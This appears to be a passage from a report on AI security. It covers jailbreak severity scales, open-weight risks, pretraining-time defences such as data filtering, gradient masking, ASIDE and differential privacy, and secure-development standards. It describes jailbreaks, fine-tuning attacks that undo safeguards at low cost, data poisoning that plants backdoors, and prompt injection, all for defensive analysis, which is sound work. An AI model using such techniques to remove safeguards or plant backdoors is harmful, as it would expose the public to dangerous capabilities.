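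When the Fable 5 dispute began, developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was, although software security has had a standard scale for vulnerabilities, CVSS, for about two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks will never be fully solved, so organisations need a standard scale to decide which to deal with first.

In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, with levels from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores four things and adds them up:

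- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, when a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, when no fix is possible soon, or when the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

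The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own scale for grading jailbreaks in November 2026. Kumari's *Explained* lists four similar factors. Each factor gets a score from 0 to 3, and the total determines a rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

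Both scales measure capability gain against what is available at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found this flaw in December 2021, whereas every scanner detects it today. The last two columns below give illustrative scores on the Forum's scale for a technique that works only on this flaw, takes little skill to use and is fairly hard to discover.

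| Factor | A score of 0 means | A score of 3 means | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | As capable as a model without safeguards | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run a largely automated attack | 2 | 2 |
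| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending or special access | Anyone can look it up | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 6 | 3 |

The model does the same thing in both columns. The sum today is still 3, but a capability gain of zero overrides it, because the Forum treats that factor as a limit on the rest. The developer should still address a jailbreak with zero capability gain, but through ordinary measures such as the platform's usage policies.

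A moving baseline keeps developers from spending their time on jailbreaks that reveal what any search engine can find. But it also makes the rating of a jailbreak of one company's model depend on everyone else's models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that an attacker whom one model refuses can move to the next. If the worst-protected model sets the baseline, jailbreaks of all the others look less serious, even though attackers as a group can do more than before.

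The baseline will probably change quickly. Meserole (2026) testified for the Forum in June that the cyber abilities of the newest models were in line with long-term trends. Reviewers should therefore date each rating, and a developer who postpones a fix because of a low score should record which tools the reviewer compared the jailbreak with.

In Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon bypass gave no capability gain, which would make it CJS-0. Anthropic wrote the draft within weeks of the ban, and it unsurprisingly supports the company's side of the argument. The scale would be more convincing if someone other than the developer did the scoring and the comparison included harder vulnerabilities than those in the original report.

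Neither scale covers biological or chemical jailbreaks. The scores also describe a technique in general, whereas Kumari reports that Microsoft judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. The same jailbreak is worse in an assistant that can open customer records than in one that can only chat, so a company that builds on a model has to make its own assessment too.

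### Weights that nobody can recall

Almost all of this assumes that the developer runs the model. With an open-weight model, the developer can still reproduce a jailbreak, rate it and train a better version, but can't replace the copies that people have already downloaded.

Old software also stays unpatched on many computers for years. But the owner of a vulnerable computer is the likely victim and usually wants the patch. With a jailbreak, the person running the model is the attacker, so he has good reason to keep the old version. Even if he downloads the new version, he can remove its protections.

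Updates work against prompt injection because a company that hosts an open-weight model for its own staff will want a version that resists injections better, and can install it. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan says in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that such companies want to know that a model has reasonable alignment built in by default. The tracker's results suggest that the models they get often lack it.

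Anthropic could obey the order of 12 June at once because it controlled access to Fable 5. No government could enforce such an order on a model whose weights are on thousands of private computers. A hosting site can delete its copy, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that only stops new downloads from that site. The developer of such a model therefore has to test it before release, including against attacks that change the weights, and has to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

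Open-weight models, such as those from Moonshot (the maker of Kimi K2.7), also affect how people rate jailbreaks of other models. Once anyone can freely download a model that can find a given class of vulnerability, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a closed model adds no capability, and no later patch can reverse that.

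## Building protection in during pretraining

Developers of open-weight models have the most to gain from protection that is hard to remove. Gary McGraw's warning about adding security afterwards implies that protection built in from the start should withstand attacks better. To test this, researchers have to pretrain models with and without the protection and then attack both. Pretraining is expensive, so they have used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

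### Filtering out hazardous text

The simplest way to keep a model from knowing something is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of research papers on hazardous subjects. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.
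2. A small classifier judged the remaining documents and removed those it considered hazardous.

In a test that included web pages, the word search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The classifier is meant to identify the harmless ones so that they stay in the training data. Building and running both stages added 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

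O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using different versions of the filter. They tested the models on WMDP's biology questions in two ways. The first was ordinary multiple choice, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model scored each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. Guessing gives about 25% on either test.

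| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering did little or no harm to general ability, and the second biology test found almost no hazardous knowledge left.

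O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training. They report that filtering withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as these post-hoc defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not give the filtered models hazardous biology knowledge. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out of the weights instead of hiding it.

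A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. An agent that can search the web could find such text itself, although an attacker could also search for it. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and abstracts.

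### How much harder filtering makes an attack

A model can withstand ten times as much fine-tuning and still be cheap to attack. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. The attacker also needs suitable text, which may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

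The size of the advantage over post-hoc methods also varies between studies. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They counted how many tokens of fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered one on medical text. At the largest size, a model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier. The two studies used different subjects, measures and post-hoc defences, so neither ratio is a general rule.

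A finer filter did much better. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to flag individual tokens, replaced the flagged tokens with a blank marker, and left them out of the training objective:

−Σₜ mₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. A page about farming that mentions a disease in one sentence loses only the medical words, while a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page. Relearning medicine now took 13 times as many tokens as it did after RMU.

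Filtering also had more effect on larger models. Ordinary training could match the 1.8-billion-parameter model's error on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing when that model was trained with token filtering, and about 1/30 when it was trained with document filtering. None of the 2026 experiments described here used a model larger than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so this trend is the main evidence about how filtering would work at commercial scale.

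Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein language models. These models learn to predict missing parts of proteins, and developers usually release them with open weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better. The filtered models gained 99% of the usual improvement with size for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones.

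Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every size. The largest model needed 12 to 20 hours on one leading GPU, which costs at most about $80. It needed fewer than 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. Most of these protein sequences are public, so finding the data wouldn't slow an attacker down much.

Developers have published few details of their filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content in 2025, but none explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Anthropic published a trial by Yanda Chen and colleagues that year, which Rathi and Radford cite as evidence that good document filters can suppress knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing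 duplicates, sexual content and personal data from a new language model's training text, but leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Every hazardous document that a filter misses teaches the model something. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed a way to reduce the damage, which is to keep the hazardous text in the training data but control which weights learn from it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject. If θ_f stands for the reserved weights and θ_r for all the others, training treats each text according to its label:

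- For text labelled hazardous, the program computes the gradient as usual but sets the part for θ_r to zero, so only θ_f changes.
- For text labelled harmless, it switches θ_f off and updates θ_r, so the model learns to work without the reserved weights.
- For text without a reliable label, it updates everything.

When training ends, the developer sets θ_f to zero, which deletes most of what the model learned about the subject.

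Some hazardous text will go unlabelled and can change any of the weights, but it mostly changes the reserved weights once they have started to specialise in the subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish, then deleting the weights reserved for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. This proportion was smaller in larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

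They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. This masked model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on biology. A model trained on strictly filtered data, which also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed the same number. A model filtered for biology alone needed 325, and one treated with RMU needed 50. The masked model kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered one, but its training took 5 to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

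*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that gives each hazardous subject its own removable module. GRAM trains all the modules in one run, and the developer then chooses which ones to switch on for each group of users. The researchers tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Filtering the training data would require a separate run for each version of the model, so GRAM produced five versions with a fifth of the compute. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, its results were close to those of filtering.

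A company could use this to give vaccine researchers a model with virology knowledge and everyone else a model without it. By contrast, a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 may unlock abilities meant only for Mythos 5's users, because the two share a model. The evidence that GRAM resists tampering is limited, however, because Roland and colleagues' attacker had only about half a million tokens of hazardous text, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

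### Teaching safe behaviour early

While filtering and masking remove knowledge, some researchers have used pretraining to teach a model how to behave. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a program scores text for safety and inserts warning markers at random points in the unsafe passages, with the markers amounting to 5% of the passages' length. Safe passages never contain the marker, so the model learns to associate it with unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and avoids those that the marker is likely to follow.

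Anyone who runs an open-weight copy can leave out that search, so protection there depends on how hard the weights themselves are to corrupt. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several models from the project. The versions pretrained with safety measures did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts full of harmful examples could still mislead them.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for removing inclinations. A model can only learn the details of a laboratory technique from the few documents that contain them. But it can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, from almost any text, because neither requires special knowledge. Some exposure to bad behaviour may even help a model recognise and refuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering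 more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Rewriting hazardous text also worked poorly. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model put errors into the hazardous biology papers, some subtle and some absurd, and mixed the altered papers into the last phase of training. They hoped it would be harder to teach the correct information to a model trained on false information than to one that simply lacked the knowledge. The altered papers slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the model's score on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the model better at guessing the answers.

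Removing knowledge from a model needn't stop a developer from later training it to refuse questions about that subject. After refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and refused ordinary questions no more often. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Separating instructions from data

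To make prompt injection harder, *ASIDE* (2025) gives instructions and data different forms inside the model. A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers. ASIDE leaves the list unchanged if the token belongs to an instruction, and rotates it by 90 degrees if the token belongs to data. With two numbers, the rotation turns

(a, b) into (−b, a).

The new list has the same length as the old one but is at right angles to it. From the first layer on, the model therefore represents the word "send" in an email differently from "send" in the user's request. An attacker can't remove this difference by choosing other words, because the software applies the rotation based on where the text came from.

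In tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, ASIDE separated instructions from data much better than the ordinary design did. It also lowered attack success rates on prompt-injection benchmarks, with no safety training and no loss of usefulness. The researchers applied ASIDE to models that had already been pretrained, so developers can make this change without repeating pretraining.

The separation is weaker than that of parameterised queries in a database, because a model with ASIDE still combines instruction and data tokens in every later layer and may follow instructions in the email. The tests covered only single exchanges, where it is clear which text is data. In a long conversation, a user may ask the model to follow instructions in a document, and someone has to decide whether to mark that text as instructions or data. ASIDE's designers suggest combining it with outside controls such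 as CaMeL.

### A privacy guarantee fixed at training time

For memorised training data, building protection in can provide a proof. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let M be a training procedure that uses random numbers, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one example is blanked out in D′. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

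P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. With a small ε, the procedure is almost as likely to produce a given kind of model without the example as with it. The number δ allows for a tiny probability beyond that limit.

Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, in this way from the start. Each training step goes like this:

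1. Compute a separate gradient for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.
2. Shorten any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no sequence has too much influence.
3. Add the gradients together, add random noise, and update the weights.

Each update used about 518,000 sequences, because the noise does less harm when it is small relative to the total. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the chance of getting a model that reproduces a certain private letter is one in a million when the letter is blanked out of the data, it is at most about 7.4 in a million when the letter is included, since e² is about 7.4.

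The guarantee covers anything an attacker can calculate from the weights, so fine-tuning can't undo it. Google also ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages and found no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model it tested had memorised some text. Applying differential privacy only in fine-tuning doesn't give the same protection, because the model may already have memorised private text in pretraining.

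Private training made VaultGemma much weaker than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. VaultGemma scored 11.2% against 39.8% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 39.1% against 61.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Google says VaultGemma is comparable in overall usefulness to non-private models from about five years earlier.

The guarantee also applies to one sequence at a time. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and for seven copies the factor e² becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too large to be a useful limit. An address that appears on many web pages therefore has little formal protection. Similarly, the guarantee limits the effect of a single poisoned document, but it gives no useful limit for the 250 that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

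### What the developer has to know in advance

All these methods except ASIDE require a developer to decide, before the most expensive stage of training, what the model should not learn. Much hazardous knowledge is also useful. The virology that helps someone make a weapon also helps others make vaccines, so filtering it out hinders both uses. GRAM avoids the choice between keeping and removing such knowledge only for a company that runs the model itself, because anyone can switch on a module included in an open release.

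A model may also learn a removed topic from the rest of its training data. Roland and colleagues removed topics from a collection of children's stories. On one of these topics, deadlines, a model trained on the remaining stories still did as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training, probably because the other stories taught it most of what it needed. With viral proteins, however, Maiwald and colleagues' models learned little about one family of viruses from the others. Hacking may be more like the stories. A developer can remove papers on cyberattacks, but a model that is good at finding and fixing ordinary bugs will probably still find some that an attacker can use.

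Mistakes in filtering pretraining data are expensive to correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments with pretraining data as costly, error-prone and slow to give results. In *Deep Ignorance*, training took about 120 times as much computing as filtering. A developer who discovers a gap in the filter after training has to repeat the training or rely on a defence added afterwards.

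Pretraining filters are also slow to adapt to a threat that nobody foresaw. Anthropic could retrain a classifier within weeks of the Fable 5 bypass, but a pretraining filter designed for biology would not have helped against it, and a new filter would have had to wait for the next model.

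## What secure development standards require

To secure a model, a developer has to filter the data before pretraining and record where it came from while collecting it, since nobody can fully reconstruct that record afterwards. Cybersecurity agencies and standards bodies have published lists of what developers should do at each stage of a model's life, and the European Union has put some duties into law.

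### What changes when the product is a model

Suppose a team is building a website where employees look up their pay. Secure development starts with a threat model, in which the team works out who might want the salary data and how they could get it. The team uses components that others have reviewed, such as a standard login library. A colleague reviews each piece of code, testers attack the site before it launches, and the team has a plan for handling reports of flaws. After fixing a flaw, the team looks for the same mistake elsewhere and works out how to avoid repeating it.

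These requirements still apply to the software around a model, but they fit the model itself less well. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) adapted the general framework for secure software from NIST, the US standards institute. They point out that AI blurs the boundary between code and data. A wrong salary in a payroll database doesn't change how the website's login works, but a model's training data determines its behaviour, so a stranger's web page in that data can act more like a line of code. The data can run to trillions of tokens, too many for colleagues to review the way they review code.

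The weights don't exist until training ends, and developers can't track everything that went into them. Booth and colleagues want developers to follow secure practices fully where they can, come as close as possible elsewhere, and record which parts of the model those practices don't cover.

### Which documents bind

Of the main documents, only the EU's AI Act is law. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023, contains recommendations from the UK and US cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, and 21 partner bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. Earlier that year, the NCSC's chief executive, Lindy Cameron, had warned against retrofitting security into AI systems, and McGraw gave a similar warning that summer.

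Booth and colleagues' practices are voluntary, and supported an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, also sets no requirements, but other documents refer developers to an earlier edition for help with threat models.

The UK government's code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI, from January 2025, is also voluntary. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade body techUK, the code and the 2023 guidelines became the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Even then, developers have to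 follow it only if a customer or a law requires it, or if they want to claim conformity.

### From design to retirement

NCSC and CISA want developers to ask during design whether the task needs AI, and whether a simpler model that is easier to explain would do. ETSI requires developers to analyse threats and manage the risk from model functions that the product doesn't use. For example, if a product handles only text but its model also accepts pictures, an attacker may be able to use pictures to attack the product.

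ETSI's most useful requirement for the training stage is that developers document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. ETSI requires this because developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Booth and colleagues also want developers to check data for signs of poisoning before using it, and to note which data has no known origin. They recommend storing reward models separately from the main model and its data, and suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights.

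ETSI requires every model to undergo a security assessment before release. It recommends independent testers but doesn't require them, so a developer can do all the testing in-house and still comply. Developers must also publish hashes of the model's components so that others can check that nobody has altered the files. Booth and colleagues recommend scanning every model for malware and backdoors, and testing it again whenever someone retrains it.

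Once a model is released, ETSI requires its developer to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and to provide security patches "where possible". If the developer can't fix a threat, it must tell the companies that run the model, and they must tell their users. Booth and colleagues suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time, since rebuilding it may take a lot of time and money. ETSI requires a company that retires a model to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

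### The duties in EU law

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders who try to change the systems' behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the systems must include measures against poisoned data, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since 27 July moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

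Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had separate duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, though those with models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. They must publish a summary of the content used for training, even for open-source models. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, they must also carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

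A developer who follows ETSI's standard has not necessarily met these duties. In slides on ETSI's work, Cadzow lists a separate study to find the gaps between ETSI's standards and the Act's requirements.

### The Berryville risk analysis

Most of these documents list practices, but McGraw's institute, BIML, started from how a large language model works. Its *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts an earlier analysis of machine learning in general, which had identified 78 risks. In an architectural risk analysis, analysts divide a system into components and look for what could go wrong in each, whether or not anyone has attacked it. BIML found 81 risks and picked out ten as the most important.

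The first of the ten, recursive pollution, can happen without an attacker. A model generates a false statement that sounds confident, someone posts it on the web, and another developer collects it as training data. In Duo's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'*, McGraw compares the effect to a guitar held too close to its amplifier. Another of the ten is data debt, the accumulated errors in datasets that are too big to check.

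BIML places 23 of the 81 risks inside a "black box" that only the developer can open. The box contains how the dataset is assembled, the dataset itself, the learning algorithm and the developer's evaluation. A customer can't tell whether the developer removed poisoned pages, or whether its tests used questions that were also in the training data. Outsiders can't easily find out by experiment either, because to compare two datasets they would have to train a model on each, which McGraw estimated in 2024 would cost over $100 million.

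The 23 risks are 28% of the total, but the black box's share of the danger may be higher or lower, because the risks differ in size and BIML chose how finely to divide them.

McGraw wants regulators to open the black box of large models. *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024) discusses a label, like the ingredients list on a can of food, that would tell buyers if a model had trained on, say, posts from the notorious web forum 4chan. McGraw accepts that the label wouldn't explain how the model works. He argues that "you cannot pen test your way to security," and so rejects the alternative of relying on penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in.

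The EU's required summary of training content is a step towards his label. ETSI's detailed record of sources goes further, but ETSI only recommends that developers share it with the companies that run their models. A developer can therefore conform to the standard while withholding the record from those companies.

### What developers show of their work

In 2021, the US National Security Commission on AI cited a survey in which few organisations had the right tools. Dark Reading (2024) reported that developers of large language models typically evaluated their training data only shallowly because there was too much of it.

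Leading developers now do much more testing, as the work on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 shows. But those tests covered the safeguards of trained models. They don't show how carefully a developer chose its data or protected the weights during training.

There is little public evidence about that earlier work. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that leading companies' statements on filtering were vague. Those companies may still have filtered their data well. They may not want attackers to learn what the filters miss, or competitors to learn what is in the data. But an outsider can't distinguish a developer with a careful secret process from one with hardly any process.

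### FAR.AI's minimum standard

A standard can also specify what a finished model must withstand and leave the developer to decide how. FAR.AI did this in July 2026 with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that version 1.0 defines a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and systematic ways of combining them. FAR.AI included only attacks that other developers already defend against in their released models, so a developer that fails can't argue that no defence exists.

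*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also says that every weakness FAR.AI found in the four models it tested belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. The best safeguards had taken more than a year of steady investment. This is good evidence that the large gap between developers comes mostly from differences in effort and priorities. FAR.AI suggests that governments make the standard a condition of public contracts. The standard would give governments a common measure for comparing developers. Developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of the previous version, which shows improvement but not whether either version is good enough.

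The standard depends on what developers have already achieved. If nobody has deployed a defence against an attack, the standard can't require one, however dangerous the attack is. It also covers only jailbreaks, so a model could pass with a backdoor or memorised private letters in its weights. If an open-weight model passed because of removable filters, the result is even weaker evidence of security, because anyone running the model can remove them.

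### Buying a model with undisclosed training data

An insurer might want to use an open-weight model to read customers' letters and draft replies. The developer might have published the weights, their hashes and some test results, but nothing about the training data.

Even with the weights, the insurer still has what BIML calls a black box, because it doesn't have the training data or records. Fine-tuning the model on the insurer's own letters won't remove the inherited risks, as McGraw says in TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*.

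ETSI's standard allows the insurer to buy a poorly documented model, but the insurer has to justify the choice in writing, for example by explaining that there was no other supplier. It must also assess the risks, add controls to reduce them, rerun evaluations of the model and share the justification with its users. The table shows the limits of the insurer's checks.

| What the insurer wants to know | Can it find out? | How, or why not |
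|---|---|---|
| Are these the files that the developer released? | It can verify this | Compare the hashes |
| Do the files run malicious code when someone opens them? | It can mostly verify this | Scan them, and open them on an isolated machine |
| How does the model handle the insurer's letters and known attacks? | It can verify this for the cases it tries | Repeat the published tests and add its own |
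| Where did the training data come from, and what did the developer remove? | It has to trust the developer | The records are private, if they exist |
| Who could change the data or weights during training? | It has to trust the developer | Only the developer or an auditor with access can check |
| Does the model have a backdoor? | No document can settle this | Poison may look like ordinary text, and scanners find only some kinds |
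| Will the model resist attacks that nobody has tried? | No document can settle this | Tests cover only the attacks that someone tried |

A matching hash does not prove that a model is safe, though it is easy to misread it that way. Natanzi and Tang distinguish between an attacker who tampers with a finished model and one who poisons its training data. Hashes and signatures help against the first attacker, but if the second has succeeded, the developer will have published a valid hash of a model that already contains a backdoor.

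Records of the data would be most useful if someone discovered an attack later. Suppose researchers find that an attacker bought an expired domain and served poisoned pages from it for ten days in March. A developer with the records ETSI recommends can check whether it collected anything from that domain on those days. The insurer can only ask the developer. Even complete records wouldn't help with poisoned data that nobody has noticed, and 250 documents among billions are easy to miss.

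The insurer therefore has to plan for a model that may have a backdoor or obey an instruction hidden in a letter. ETSI requires the insurer to give the model only the permissions it needs. The model could read one customer's letter and file at a time and draft a reply, which a clerk would check and send. The insurer should also keep another way of answering letters in case it has to switch the model off.

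### Requirements that nobody can fully meet

ETSI requires developers and operators to "ensure" that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but nobody knows how to do this for a large language model. A critic could say that no developer meets this requirement as written, and that a looser reading would let any developer pass with enough paperwork. The NIST framework has a similar problem. Teams following it should look for similar vulnerabilities and eradicate the whole class, but Booth and colleagues added no advice on how to do this for a model. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of parameterised queries, which a team can use to prevent SQL injection and an inspector can check for.

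Defenders can reply that the standards don't promise complete security. ETSI acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls people apply. Developers can also fully meet many of the other requirements, including those on hashes, data records, access limits and flaw reporting. Some of these measures prove useful in unplanned ways, as LAION's hashes did when it had to remove links to abuse images.

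This reply is convincing for requirements that an inspector can check. It is much weaker for the requirement to withstand attacks, where a certificate of conformity mainly shows that the developer made an effort. A buyer should also ask for test results, including who attacked the model, how long they spent, what they knew about its defences and how often they succeeded.
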